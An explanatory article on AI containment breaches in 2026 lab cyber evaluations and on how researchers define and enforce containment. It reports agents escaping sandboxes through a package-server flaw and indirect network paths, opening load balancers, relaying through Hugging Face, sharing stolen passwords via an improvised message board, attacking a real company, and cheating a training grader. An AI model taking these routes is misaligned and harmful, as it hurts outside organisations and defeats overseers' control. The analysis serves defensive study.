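# Containment breaches of AI systems in research labs: what counts as one and how institutions judge it

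## Why AI labs run capable systems in closed environments

Containment is the set of barriers and rules that limit what an AI system can reach, send and receive. A containment breach occurs when the system, or a person acting for it, crosses those limits without authorisation. Leading AI companies depend on containment when they train and test systems whose abilities they do not yet know. The subject moved from theory into the news in the summer of 2026, when two of those companies, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of the Claude models), and a British government body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), each disclosed that systems under test had acted on computers outside the test.

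### The agent and the machine it works on

All of these systems were AI agents. An agent is usually defined, as in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, as a model connected to tools that acts on its own over many steps. A chatbot that explains how to sort a spreadsheet is only a model, but the same model becomes an agent when it can open the file, run code on it and save the result. An agent works in a loop. The model receives a text describing the task and writes a command. A surrounding program, the harness, runs the command on a computer and returns the output as text, and the model then writes its next command. This can go on for many hours; the test runs that Anthropic examined after its incidents each took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

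The model's commands run in a sandbox, a computer isolated from other machines and the internet. OpenAI's sandboxes are virtual computers in the cloud, and an agent asked to edit a PowerPoint file edits it there. The model itself usually runs elsewhere, on the developer's servers. The sandbox confines the effects of the model's commands, so an agent can breach containment without the model being copied or moved.

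The practice of running untrusted software in a closed environment is older than AI agents. NIST's *Sandbox*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a tightly controlled environment that gives an untrusted program only the permissions it needs. Its example is a Java applet, a small program that web pages used to run inside a visitor's browser. Even a malicious applet did only what its author had written, whereas an AI agent can read the error message when one approach fails and try another.

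Engineers commonly build sandboxes using either containers or virtual machines. NIST's *Container* defines a container as a method of packaging an application and running it securely in a virtualised environment. A container isolates one program and its files but shares the core of the host computer's operating system. Containers start in moments, so a lab can run many tests side by side on one server. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer, including the operating system, and a program inside has to break out of the virtual machine before it can reach the host. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI used virtual machines to keep the agents it tested separate from the rest of its systems.

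Whichever kind of isolation a lab uses, it must separately decide which outside machines the sandbox may contact. Much ordinary work requires some outbound network access, which is the ability to open connections from inside the sandbox to machines elsewhere. For example, an agent writing a program often has to download packages of ready-made code. In its first disclosure, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described giving its test sandboxes limited access. They had no direct route to the internet, but they could reach an internal server that fetched packages from public registries and stored copies. Because that server did have a direct route to the internet, the arrangement was only as secure as the server's software.

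OpenAI's models found a flaw in that software that nobody had known about. Security specialists call such a flaw a zero-day vulnerability because the software's maker has had no days to fix it. NIST's *zero day attack* defines a zero-day attack as one that exploits a previously unknown hardware, firmware or software vulnerability. Checking a sandbox against a list of known flaws cannot rule out a zero-day. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) records that its agents got past this sandbox even though the company had tested and validated it.

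Current models usually write out their reasoning between commands, which researchers call the model's chain of thought. In an example OpenAI gives from training, an agent tasked with recreating a piece of software found a flaw in its testing interface that let it copy the original program into its answer. It wrote, "We exfiltrated package, but allowed? We just need solve. Fine." (To exfiltrate data is to carry it out of a system.) Labs run automated monitors over this text, and investigators rely heavily on it because it is the closest thing they have to a record of how an agent understood its situation, though the record is incomplete. In July, Anthropic inferred from its models' written reasoning that they had believed they were in a simulation, but in September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims on that basis.

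### Testing with the safeguards off

The incidents of 2026 came mainly from capture-the-flag exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the tester hides a piece of secret information, the flag, on another machine in the network and tells the agent to break in and retrieve it, without prescribing a method. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, by Irregular, a security firm that tests models for the large labs, describes an elaborate version that measures whether a model could help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company get into a database. The agent has to survey the company's systems, find private keys, extract the data and try to avoid detection inside a simulated network.

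A publicly released model would refuse much of this, or a filter would block it. Developers train their models to decline harmful requests and add classifiers (separate programs that read inputs and outputs and block dangerous material), standing instructions and monitoring. Testers remove some of these safeguards, but not always the same ones. AISI switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. Anthropic's models ran without classifiers or the usual monitoring but kept their safety training, unlike the "helpful-only" versions the company sometimes uses in tests. OpenAI ran its models without its production classifiers and used versions that were less likely to refuse cyber tasks. "Without safeguards" is therefore an imprecise description, and anyone judging an incident has to ask which safeguards remained on.

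Labs have reason to remove safeguards during testing because safeguards can hide what a model is able to do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes test results as a lower bound, since an agent that completes a task can certainly do at least that much. A failure proves much less. If a classifier stops an attack at its third step, the tester learns something about the classifier but not whether the model could have managed the fourth. Labs want to know what the model can do without safeguards so they can judge how strong the released product's safeguards must be, and because an attacker who gets around those safeguards will be using the same unprotected model.

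Such tests use a stripped-down product that nobody can buy, which hardly matters for measuring ability but matters a good deal for measuring behaviour. After its incident, OpenAI measured how readily a model attacks the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym, a difficult set of exercises in exploiting software flaws. Restoring the harness and standing instructions of the public ChatGPT could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. The tests are therefore a poor guide to how often customers would encounter this conduct. The reduction also shows how much protection testers give up by removing those parts of the product, which leaves them relying mostly on the sandbox.

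Anthropic acknowledged in its July account that testing without the safeguards used at release "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained." A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, when it needed several.

Cyber tests put unusual strain on that layer because the skill they measure, breaking into a secured computer, is much the same skill that gets an agent out of a sandbox. Anthropic adds that these tests reward persistence and creativity in working around obstacles, and that testers run them many thousands of times, which gives rare behaviour many chances to appear. If the target is offline or the task has no solution, agents often look for another way to finish, which may take them outside the boundary.

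Monitoring the runs is difficult because the logs of a hacking test are full of attacks that the tester asked for, and Irregular reports that existing monitoring tools flag most of these legitimate actions as problems. The actions of real concern appeared in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. The lab also has to choose its barriers before running the test, when it doesn't yet know how strong they need to be.

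Cutting off the internet entirely would remove much of the danger but make tests somewhat less realistic. Real attackers go online, and Irregular argues that threat scenarios lose fidelity when the agent cannot. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, announced that the institute could resume most of its evaluations with tighter internet controls, live monitoring and revised test designs.

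Anthropic has adopted a stricter default of running its cyber tests without internet access. The only outside connection should be to the model's own interface, with exceptions worked out case by case. AISI has moved partway towards this position and now requires testers to justify internet access. That requirement seems right, because testers can repeat a closed test with more access if it understates a model's ability, but they cannot undo an attack on a real company.

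### Training, evaluation and internal use

Evaluation is one of three settings in which containment matters, and the people answerable for it differ from one to another.

A lab normally runs training on its own. Much agent training is reinforcement learning: the model attempts a task in a sandbox, an automatic grader scores the result, and the training process strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. Crossing the sandbox boundary during training can do lasting damage, because if it raises the score, the model learns to do it again. The agent that copied the original program received a high reward. OpenAI found that complex cheating of this sort had become more common over a training run that contributed to the model behind most of its July incident. It thinks the reinforcement may have played a part.

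Training tasks are hard to check because there are so many of them. In April 2026 Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use. The faults included broken tasks, set-up errors and rewards that a model could collect by cheating.

Responsibility for evaluations is often divided. Labs run many tests themselves, but they also bring in public testers such as AISI and private ones such as Irregular. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run a model through thousands of simulations. The lab supplies the model, and the outside tester often builds the environment. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) said it would review how it and such testers agree on scope, who assesses requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, what the two sides expect on isolation, passwords and monitoring, when a run must stop, and who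 notifies whom afterwards. Each side can assume that the other has checked any of these points.

In tests run with its partner Irregular, Anthropic told its models in their prompts that they had no internet access. They did have access, because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding with Irregular. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that models from Meta and OpenAI had also compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests. Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to confirm before each evaluation that the sandbox is sealed. Testers should also have the model try to break out under close human supervision, check that the task can be solved, state in the prompt what is off limits, and watch each run live so that they can stop it if the model goes outside those limits.

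In internal use, the lab's own staff run agents, mainly to write code. These agents need access to real systems to be of much help, so complete isolation is rarely practical and labs have to rely more on review and monitoring. The lab is responsible because it owns the systems, and in practice the employee who starts the agent is responsible too. Anthropic runs its most autonomous internal agents in sandboxes or under classifiers, and uses software to review changes to its infrastructure code before they take effect. It is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

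Before the summer of 2026, the labs monitored some of these settings more closely than others. OpenAI used monitors to read the chain of thought in many of its most advanced training runs and in a significant majority of its internal coding work, but not in the evaluations that led to the July incident. Anthropic had spent months strengthening its internal security and concluded afterwards that the effort had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all." Both companies had left a gap in their supervision of evaluations, where they had deliberately removed other protections.

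### What the labs reported, and what they left open

Between 21 July and 4 August 2026, all three organisations disclosed their cases publicly but classified them differently. OpenAI called its case, in which models broke out of isolation, an "unprecedented cyber incident". Anthropic, whose models had used a connection left open by mistake, first judged its cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, but changed that assessment in September. AISI stressed that no agent had escaped its sandbox, but declared a security incident because of what the agents had done with the access it gave them. Irregular holds that the case in which models attacked a real company with the same name as a fictional target reveals nothing particularly notable about any specific model.

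A review body, meaning any group that judges an incident, also faces this disagreement. According to The Decoder, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, wants outside investigators to establish which models took part and under what conditions, which safeguards were active, and how the agent's reasoning developed. METR also wants them to find out whether the agent deceived people or colluded with other copies, and whether training had reinforced the behaviour. Even with good answers, the review body would still have to decide which incidents count as containment breaches. An agent might exploit a hidden flaw, use a connection that someone forgot to close, or use a permitted connection for a purpose nobody approved. In each case, the review body must also decide how much to attribute to the model and how much to the people who set up the test.

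## How researchers have defined containment

Researchers began defining containment decades before labs had AI agents to contain. Their definitions differ over what has to stay inside (data, messages, actions or harm in general), so the same event can count as a breach under one definition but not under another.

### Confining a program

The oldest of these definitions comes from computer security. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs somebody else's program, called the service, on a shared computer and has to give it confidential data to work on. He asked how to confine the service so that it could transmit information only to the program that called it. He wanted a method that would work for any program, whatever its author had put in it.

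Ordinary access controls do not solve this problem, because the service already has permission to read the data. Lampson pointed out that leaks are also hard to notice because they generally leave no sign, unlike the wrong answers from a service that does its job badly.

Lampson sorted the possible leaks by the channel that carries them. A service can write data into storage that another program reads later. It can also misuse what he called a legitimate channel, which exists to carry information out. In his example, the service's owner must receive a copy of the customer's bill, and the service can encode the customer's data in the amount. A covert channel is a path that was not intended to carry information at all. For instance, a service that alternates between heavy and light work affects the speed of the whole computer, and another program can observe the pattern.

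His simplest remedy was total isolation, in which a confined program calls no others. He thought this impractical, since even routine requests to the operating system can leak information. He replaced it with a rule he named transitivity, which requires the customer to confine any untrusted program that a confined program calls. In OpenAI's July incident, the rule would have required the company either to trust the package server or to confine it as tightly as the sandboxes that called it.

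Lampson added two rules for legitimate and covert channels. The first, masking, lets the customer decide what goes into every such channel. For the bill, the customer works out the amount and the owner can only accept or refuse the job. The second, enforcement, requires the operating system to hold the program to those decisions, slowing it down if necessary. Because enforcement can take substantial resources, Lampson also allowed the system to tolerate a covert channel but cap how much information it can carry. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, argues that such a cap need not limit the harm when the programs are capable AI agents, since a single yes-or-no answer may be the most damaging fact in the file. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

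### Confining an intelligence

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers suggested creating machines more intelligent than people inside a simulated world on a computer, so that people could study them without letting them act on the real world. Ideally the simulation would be leakproof, meaning that nothing escapes from it. But he argued that a truly leakproof simulation is "impossible, or at least pointless", because observers have to look at it to learn anything, and looking lets out information that affects them.

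Chalmers therefore wanted to restrict what goes into the system as well. A system that had read human texts could model its observers' psychology and work out how to persuade them to release it. He cited experiments by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky in which one person played the AI and tried to talk another into letting it out. Lampson had treated the customer as the party to protect, but in Chalmers's account the observer could also cause containment to fail. Chalmers expected that no simulation would hold a vastly superior intelligence, but he still recommended simulations for the early stages because they were almost certainly safer than giving such a system a body.

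In 2012, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined a narrower arrangement they called an oracle, an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. In Lampson's terms, an oracle has one legitimate channel, which its designers leave open on purpose. The remaining danger is that a reader may act on a misleading answer. The three researchers thought an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but still potentially dangerous. The agents that labs tested in 2026 fall outside this definition because a harness carries out the commands they write.

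Yampolskiy (2012), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, applied Lampson's vocabulary to Chalmers's problem. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, defined the task as restricting an AI to an environment from which it cannot exchange information with the outside, over legitimate or covert channels, unless whoever is in charge of the confinement has authorised the exchange. His later essay, *The AI containment problem*, gives a text terminal as an example of a legitimate channel and a processor's cooling fan, which an AI might use to signal in Morse code, as an example of a covert one. Under Yampolskiy's definition, containment fails if information can pass in either direction without authorisation. He expected confinement only to provide extra time, and he held that nobody should ever let an AI out of the box.

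Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, gave containment a more limited purpose, which is to test artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a person at most mental tasks. They asked how to build a container in which developers can test such a system safely and reliably without knowing its motives or abilities. A system that passes may eventually leave the container.

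The same three researchers developed the idea in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017). They begin with what an unsafe system might do: falsify its tests, acquire resources, hide dormant copies of itself in hardware, or break into computers on the internet. They define containment as the set of barriers that prevent those actions. They treat "boxing", "confinement" and "containment" as synonyms, but their definition is broader than Lampson's, because a system can breach containment without sending anything out, for example by altering its own test results inside the sandbox. The guidelines therefore do not regard disconnection from the internet as sufficient, since it does not protect the tests, the monitoring or the hardware.

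Babcock and colleagues divide the work into seven subproblems:

- Threat modelling: estimating what the system might be able and inclined to do.
- The trade-off between security and usability: researchers may break a container's protections if it gets in the way of their work.
- Concrete mechanisms: the barriers themselves.
- Sensitive information management: deciding what the system should not learn, and which facts it could use to manipulate people.
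- Human factors: the ways in which the system might influence the people near it.
- Tripwires: alarms that detect dangerous behaviour and can trigger a shutdown.
- Graceful degradation: designing the container so that one failed barrier does not open the whole of it.

The guidelines recommend combining several dissimilar mechanisms for graceful degradation, since each may contain bugs. The researchers based this advice on a survey of existing products, in which every major sandboxing and virtualisation product had had critical vulnerabilities within the previous two years. Anthropic's 2026 cyber tests had little of this redundancy.

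### The argument that containment is undecidable

These researchers mostly expected containment to fail in practice against a sufficiently intelligent system. In 2016, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues circulated an argument that complete containment is impossible in principle, which they published in a journal in 2021 as *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*.

Their argument uses a result from the mathematics of computing. Some programs eventually stop, and others run forever. The halting problem is to find one general procedure that takes any program and any input and always reports correctly, in a finite time, whether the program will halt. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such procedure exists. The usual proof is by contradiction. If the procedure existed, someone could write a program that used it to predict whether the program itself would halt and then did the opposite, making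 the prediction wrong. Mathematicians call a yes-or-no problem undecidable if no procedure solves it in every case.

Alfonseca and colleagues describe a superintelligent machine as a program R that takes the state of the world, D, as input and acts on the world according to its output. They count the machine as containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict that running R on D will harm humans, and lets it act otherwise. The strategy needs a function, Harm(R, D), that returns TRUE if the run would harm humans and FALSE otherwise. The function must compute this without causing harm itself, so it has to simulate the run in isolation.

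1. Suppose that Harm gives the correct answer, in a finite time, for every program and every input.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, which first runs T on I in isolation and then, if that run ever finishes, performs an action that harms humans.
3. HaltHarm harms humans if and only if T halts on I. If T runs for ever, HaltHarm never reaches the harmful step.
4. Apply Harm to the new program. Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) returns TRUE if and only if T halts on I. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem for every T and I, which contradicts Turing's result, so no such function exists.

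No algorithm can block every harmful run and allow all the others, because it would have to compute Harm. To apply the theorem to superintelligence, the authors assume that the machine can run any program a general-purpose computer can, and that at least one of its possible actions harms humans.

The proof is valid, but it covers less than the paper's title suggests. It rules out a single procedure that is right about all programs, but leaves open whether a lab can correctly judge the particular program it wants to run. Yampolskiy, who is himself pessimistic about containment, writes in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that the result holds "only for arbitrary programs". Many programs are easy to judge; for example, one that adds two numbers and stops is harmless. A checker could also answer "unknown" in hard cases and block every program it failed to clear. A lab could reasonably accept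 that this would block some harmless programs, although the checker would then fail the definition used in the proof, which requires harmless programs to run.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They grant that approximate solutions are possible, with an error rate that is arbitrarily small but never zero, and that engineers can formally verify restricted kinds of software, such as programs for scheduling trains. They reply that nobody would want a superintelligence restricted this way, since work on problems like epidemics and poverty requires a general programming language, powerful sensors and the state of the world as input.

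They add that even tiny programs can be very hard to judge, citing the busy beaver problem, which asks which halting machine of a given size writes the most symbols. When they wrote, nobody knew the answer for machines with five internal states. The general problem is undecidable, but particular cases can be solved. An online collaboration settled the five-state case in 2024 with a computer-checked proof, after decades of work on a machine far simpler than any AI system.

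The argument also depends on treating containment as prediction. Lampson understood confinement as a constraint imposed on a program while it runs, so he did not need to predict what the program would do. A computer with no connections can confine a program that nobody understands, and the theorem does not apply to that kind of barrier. It becomes relevant when people must decide whether to open the barrier or act on an answer that has come through it, because those decisions depend on predicting harm.

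### Three current uses of the word

AI companies often use "containment" to mean protecting a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), the company's first framework for managing catastrophic risks, required "containment measures" for storing weights, with stricter measures at each AI safety level. At the level Anthropic was then preparing for, the measures had to make non-state attackers unlikely to succeed in stealing the weights and ensure that states could do so only at significant expense. Anthropic has since revised the policy several times, with version 3.0 dated 24 February 2026 in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

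*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which assesses twelve companies' policies, uses the term in the same way. It defines containment measures as information security controls that prevent theft of a model or "self-exfiltration", in which the model copies itself out. Anthropic's 2023 policy likewise grouped a stolen model and one that "autonomously escapes during internal use" together as containment risks. Some of the same controls protect against both dangers, but an agent, unlike a thief, starts inside the lab's systems with whatever access its task requires.

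Babcock and colleagues meant containment in the sense of keeping a system in, which concerns what the system does while it runs. If an agent attacked an outside company from its sandbox, a developer that checked only whether the model's weights were secure would miss the attack.

Incident responders use "containment" for what they do after a barrier has failed. NIST's standard guide to computer security incidents places "containment, eradication and recovery" after detection and analysis. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) applies this usage to catastrophes in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. He defines containment as the steps that halt an incident already under way by cutting off what the systems depend on, such as data centres, networks and electricity. For accidents, he recommends automatic circuit-breakers prepared in advance, and for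 a system that resists, escalating measures. The system may survive containment, and eliminating the threat is a separate, later step.

Gruetzemacher writes about events far larger than the breaches of 2026, but security teams use "containment" in the same way when they disconnect a compromised server. A company that says it has "contained" an incident may therefore mean that a system got out and somebody then stopped it.

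### Enforced and permitted boundaries

People who agree that containment means keeping a system in can still disagree about where the boundary lies. One approach defines the boundary by the barrier, so the system may reach whatever the barrier lets it reach. The other defines it by the rules, so the system may reach only what the people in charge have allowed. *The AGI Containment Problem* separates the barrier from the rules by leaving the mechanism to the container and the policy to its developers. Yampolskiy's 2012 definition takes the rule-based approach, since it depends on authorisation.

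Lampson's bill shows how the two approaches can give different answers. Suppose a firm runs an outside accounting service on its confidential records, under a rule that the service's owner may learn only the price of the job. The barrier blocks every message to the owner except a bill in a fixed format. The service then chooses the last digit of the price to indicate whether the firm is close to bankruptcy. The bill is in the right format and travels by the approved route, and no part of the barrier has malfunctioned. The service stayed within the boundary if the boundary is what the barrier enforces, but crossed it by sending the bill if the boundary is what the rule permits.

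If the boundary is taken literally to be whatever the barrier blocks, almost nothing counts as a breach, because any agent that gets through was free to pass at that point. Even a connection that somebody forgot to close would count as permitted. The only way to avoid this result is to ask what the builders meant the barrier to stop, and the answer is a rule. The definition is still attractive in practice because investigators can see what the barrier blocked from logs and settings, without asking what anyone intended.

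Defining the boundary by the rules works in both cases and is the better starting point for judging an incident, if someone set clear rules before the run. The accounting firm knew exactly what the owner was allowed to learn, but a tester who gives an agent internet access to download tools has decided much less about which other machines it may contact. If investigators have to supply the missing rule afterwards, they will be tempted to write it to fit whatever went wrong.

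## Physical containment and network containment

Once a lab has decided what an agent may access, it needs barriers to enforce that decision. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom divided methods of "boxing" an AI into physical and informational. Alfonseca and colleagues summarize both as ways to limit the system's sensors and actuators, which it uses to take in information and act on the world.

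Physical containment places the machine in a closed container and removes anything it could use to act outside, such as a robotic arm. According to an account of Bostrom's book published by IEET, an institute for the ethics of emerging technology, Bostrom noticed that a computer can generate radio waves just by moving electrons around its processor. The container may therefore need a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. Informational containment restricts what passes in and out. At the extreme, people type questions to the AI and it can answer only yes or no. Bostrom thought a lab could combine the two methods but could hardly achieve perfect isolation, because any contact with a person compromises it.

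AI labs draw the line slightly differently. For them, physical containment means separation by hardware and location, such as a machine with no network connection in a locked room. Network containment means using software rules to limit which connections a machine may make. A practical test is what it would take to open a closed path. The lab has network containment if changing a setting is enough, and physical containment if somebody has to plug in a cable or carry a disk across the room. Bostrom's informational containment could be either, since a lab can restrict information by filtering a connection or by having no connection at all.

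A sandbox also has to stop the agent from taking over the computer that hosts it. UK AISI therefore grades a test's isolation separately for tooling (which tools the model can use, and whether it can run code), host (whether it can escape to or compromise the host computer) and network (which outside systems it can contact). A test can have strong isolation in one of these areas and weak isolation in another. Anthropic notes that in the July cases at Irregular, its models didn't need to hack their way out, because the network connection was open.

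### What crosses an air gap

An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a machine or group of machines and the outside world. It blocks every attack that needs a live connection, including attacks through undiscovered flaws. It also holds if an agent takes complete control of its own machine, because the agent has no connection to reconfigure.

Network containment lacks that last property because its barriers are software. In July, agents gained administrative control of part of OpenAI's cloud and opened new connections from the inside by creating load balancers, which accept traffic and pass it on to internal servers. OpenAI wrote in its technical report on the incident that this potentially exposed some of its research infrastructure to the internet.

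Air gaps can also fail because people still have to bring in data and software, usually on removable media. Investigators believe that infected USB sticks brought Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, to machines with no internet connection. Removing malware from a computer may not be enough, because some malware, listed in Babcock's slides on containers for AGI, hides in a USB device's built-in software and can reinfect the computer.

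Signals also cross an air gap, because electronic equipment gives off radio waves and draws power in patterns that someone nearby may be able to decode. Secure facilities guard against this with metal shielding, filtered power supplies and a ban on wireless devices. This route probably matters less for an AI agent than for a spy, because a signal has no effect unless a device outside the machine is ready to receive it. Phones and laptops could receive such signals, so there is still reason to keep them out of the room.

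Limits on cables and disks don't stop people who work in the lab from carrying out what they remember. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that some of the most valuable know-how in AI can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

### How RAND grades isolation

The research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts and drew up five security levels, SL1 to SL5, for protecting a model's weights. Each level specifies the attackers it should stop and includes all the measures of the levels below it.

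| Level | Attackers it should stop | How it isolates the weights | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Ordinary cloud data centres with access controls | None specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights only on servers, in guarded data centres | None specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Dedicated devices; staff use the weights through restricted interfaces or on an isolated network | Two |
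| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | A physically separate set-up, with hardware limits on output and no personal devices nearby | Four |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, or sealed hardware that cannot release the weights | Eight |

Containment at the lower levels relies mainly on network rules. From SL4 upwards, RAND wants limits at critical points built into hardware rather than enforced by software alone. One example is a cable that can carry only a limited amount of data. Another is a data diode, which lets data through in one direction only. It can send monitoring logs to a separate network where an intruder cannot edit them.

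Limiting how much data a server can send out helps protect model weights because the weights are large. In one of RAND's examples for SL3, a server returns at most 400 kilobytes an hour, or about 3.5 gigabytes a year. At that rate, copying a one-terabyte model would take around 285 years. Because a thief could make do with a compressed copy or part of the model, RAND suggests assuming that the useful size is at least ten times smaller. Copying a tenth of the terabyte would still take more than 28 years.

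The same limit would do little to contain an agent's actions. Commands and passwords are short, and 400 kilobytes an hour is enough for about 10,000 messages of 40 characters. A lab could therefore reach a high RAND level for its weights and still run agents that can attack other companies.

Research slows sharply as the security level rises. RAND warns that even SL3 would require changes to many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging models and studying their internals, because that software needs full access to the weights. At SL4, a change to the code that handles the weights would wait at least 24 hours for review. Popular machine-learning platforms probably would not pass the software checks because they depend on a lot of outside code. At SL5, engineers could not connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix an urgent fault.

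The experts disagreed most about these expensive measures. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about output limits, which some considered very effective and others considered useless and harmful to legitimate work. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) has since set out what the highest level, SL5, would require. It is a preliminary draft, dated March 2026, from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security engineers from the leading labs. The task force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and specialised chips.

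The draft puts model development, training and internal use on a network with no outside connections. The network may span several linked sites, so "air-gapped" describes the network as a whole and not each machine. Every link between sites must pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers. Inside the network, "weight enclaves" hold the most sensitive models. Each enclave sits in a single building, runs only tested and signed code, and has a hardware limit on how much data can leave it. Larger transfers must go on encrypted disks. The buildings have entrances with interlocking doors and, where safety codes allow, no windows. Two authorised people must be present at all times.

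Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that, under their draft, researchers could not write and run code interactively inside an enclave. Training one model across several sites might become infeasible, or might require exchanging updates once a day by disk. They leave undecided whether any long-distance link can withstand a state attacker, even with several encryption devices in a row. The draft also requires labs to hold outside data in a separate area and screen it for hidden attacks on the models, but they concede that no current screening method is good enough against a sophisticated attacker.

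The SL5 draft says that a misaligned model could act as an insider and try to copy itself out. It argues that defences against states would cover much of this danger, but it includes no measures specifically for misaligned AI. AI-run experiments take place in confined machines outside the enclaves but still on the closed network. Official standards are also at an early stage. In July 2026, the agenda for a NIST workshop (NIST, 2026) listed separate talks on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3, and a government framework for securing AI data centres.

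### Why no direct internet access is not no access

Most agent tests run under network containment, because agents need software and data from elsewhere. Before July, OpenAI ran these tests in containers and set separate network rules for each kind of work. Some runs had no internet access, some could use the package server, and others could read web pages through a controlled cache.

A small graph shows the difficulty with this design. Let S be the sandbox, P the package server and I the internet, and draw an arrow from one machine to another if the first can open a connection to the second. At the start there are three arrows:

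- S → I, the direct link;
- S → P, so that the agent can request packages;
- P → I, so that the server can fetch packages it does not have.

Cutting the direct link, S → I, still leaves an indirect path, S → P → I, which reaches a forbidden system through a permitted one. A matrix shows the same result. In table A, each remaining direct link is a 1 and every other entry is a 0, so the entry for S and I is 0. Multiplying the table by itself counts the two-step routes, and the entry for S and I in the product is A(S,P) × A(P,I) = 1 × 1 = 1, which is the indirect path through P.

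A server that works as intended passes on only requests for packages from approved registries, so a route through it on the network graph does not give the agent free use of the internet. But if the agent finds a flaw that makes the server fetch something else, the agent can reach anything the server can reach from inside the sandbox.

Repairing a flaw in the package server leaves the route through it in place. In early July, OpenAI found that agents had compromised the server. It rebuilt the server, blocked the functions the agents had used and withdrew the shared password. The new server went online on 6 July, and by 8 July agents had reached the internet again. To remove the route, a lab has to cut one of the two remaining arrows. Cutting S → P leaves the agent without packages. Cutting P → I requires staff to load packages in advance, and an agent that needs a missing one has to wait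 or fail. The second option is slower than live fetching but seems reasonable for tests of hacking ability, where the tester can usually list the necessary tools beforehand.

A lab may limit an AI system's connections to a short list of websites, but some websites fetch other pages on a visitor's behalf. If one of these is on the list, the system can use it to indirectly reach sites that are not. In May, OpenAI's agents used their access through the web cache to build a relay on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, and then sent a Google search through it.

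### Isolation between agents

The graph so far has one sandbox, but labs run thousands at once. Suppose a second sandbox, T, is allowed to read the web through a cache, and both S and T can use the package server. The lab then cuts P → I, so the server has no outside connection. S can still leave a note on the server asking for a file, and T can read the note, download the file and store it where S will find it. No series of arrows leads from S to T, because the server never opens a connection to T, but T gets the note by reading it from the server. A map of connections can miss such a path, so the lab also needs a map of where each sandbox can write and which other sandboxes can read from there.

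OpenAI's agents used their package server similarly. On 12 May, according to OpenAI, an agent that lacked a file left the message "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, creating an improvised message board on the server. They did not need to exploit a software flaw to do this, because OpenAI had given them a shared password that let them write files. After the rebuild, agents wrote messages in folder names instead.

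The board let every agent use what any one of them discovered. One agent posted 14 passwords belonging to Hugging Face users, and another read protected data with a credential it had found on the board. Agents also have to be isolated from those in earlier runs. On 19 July, agents based on a different model recovered keys and code that earlier agents had left on the server and used them to regain administrator access.

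Babcock listed "test isolation" and "secure reset" among the properties an AGI container must guarantee. A sandbox that shares a writable server with other sandboxes has neither, even if it blocks the internet completely. So the separation between sandboxes is also a boundary. If the lab meant two agents to work separately, one that passes a password to the other has crossed this boundary, even if neither contacts an outside machine.

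### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed in 2026

OpenAI removed the package server from its research sandboxes and set new rules for high-risk work. Untrusted code written by models must now run in sandboxes built on virtual machines instead of ordinary containers. These sandboxes have two separate layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one across the wider computer cluster. High-risk work may not have direct internet access or "transitive" access, OpenAI's term for access through an indirect path. Further controls are meant to stop an agent, or a service it has compromised, from changing its own network boundary.

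OpenAI makes one exception by letting high-risk work use a cached internet service when a specific task needs it. The cache gives no live route out as long as requests from the sandbox cannot make it fetch anything new. But other research work can get permission for live fetching through the same service, so the separation depends on the service correctly distinguishing the two kinds of work. Testers would have to check this as carefully as they check the sandbox.

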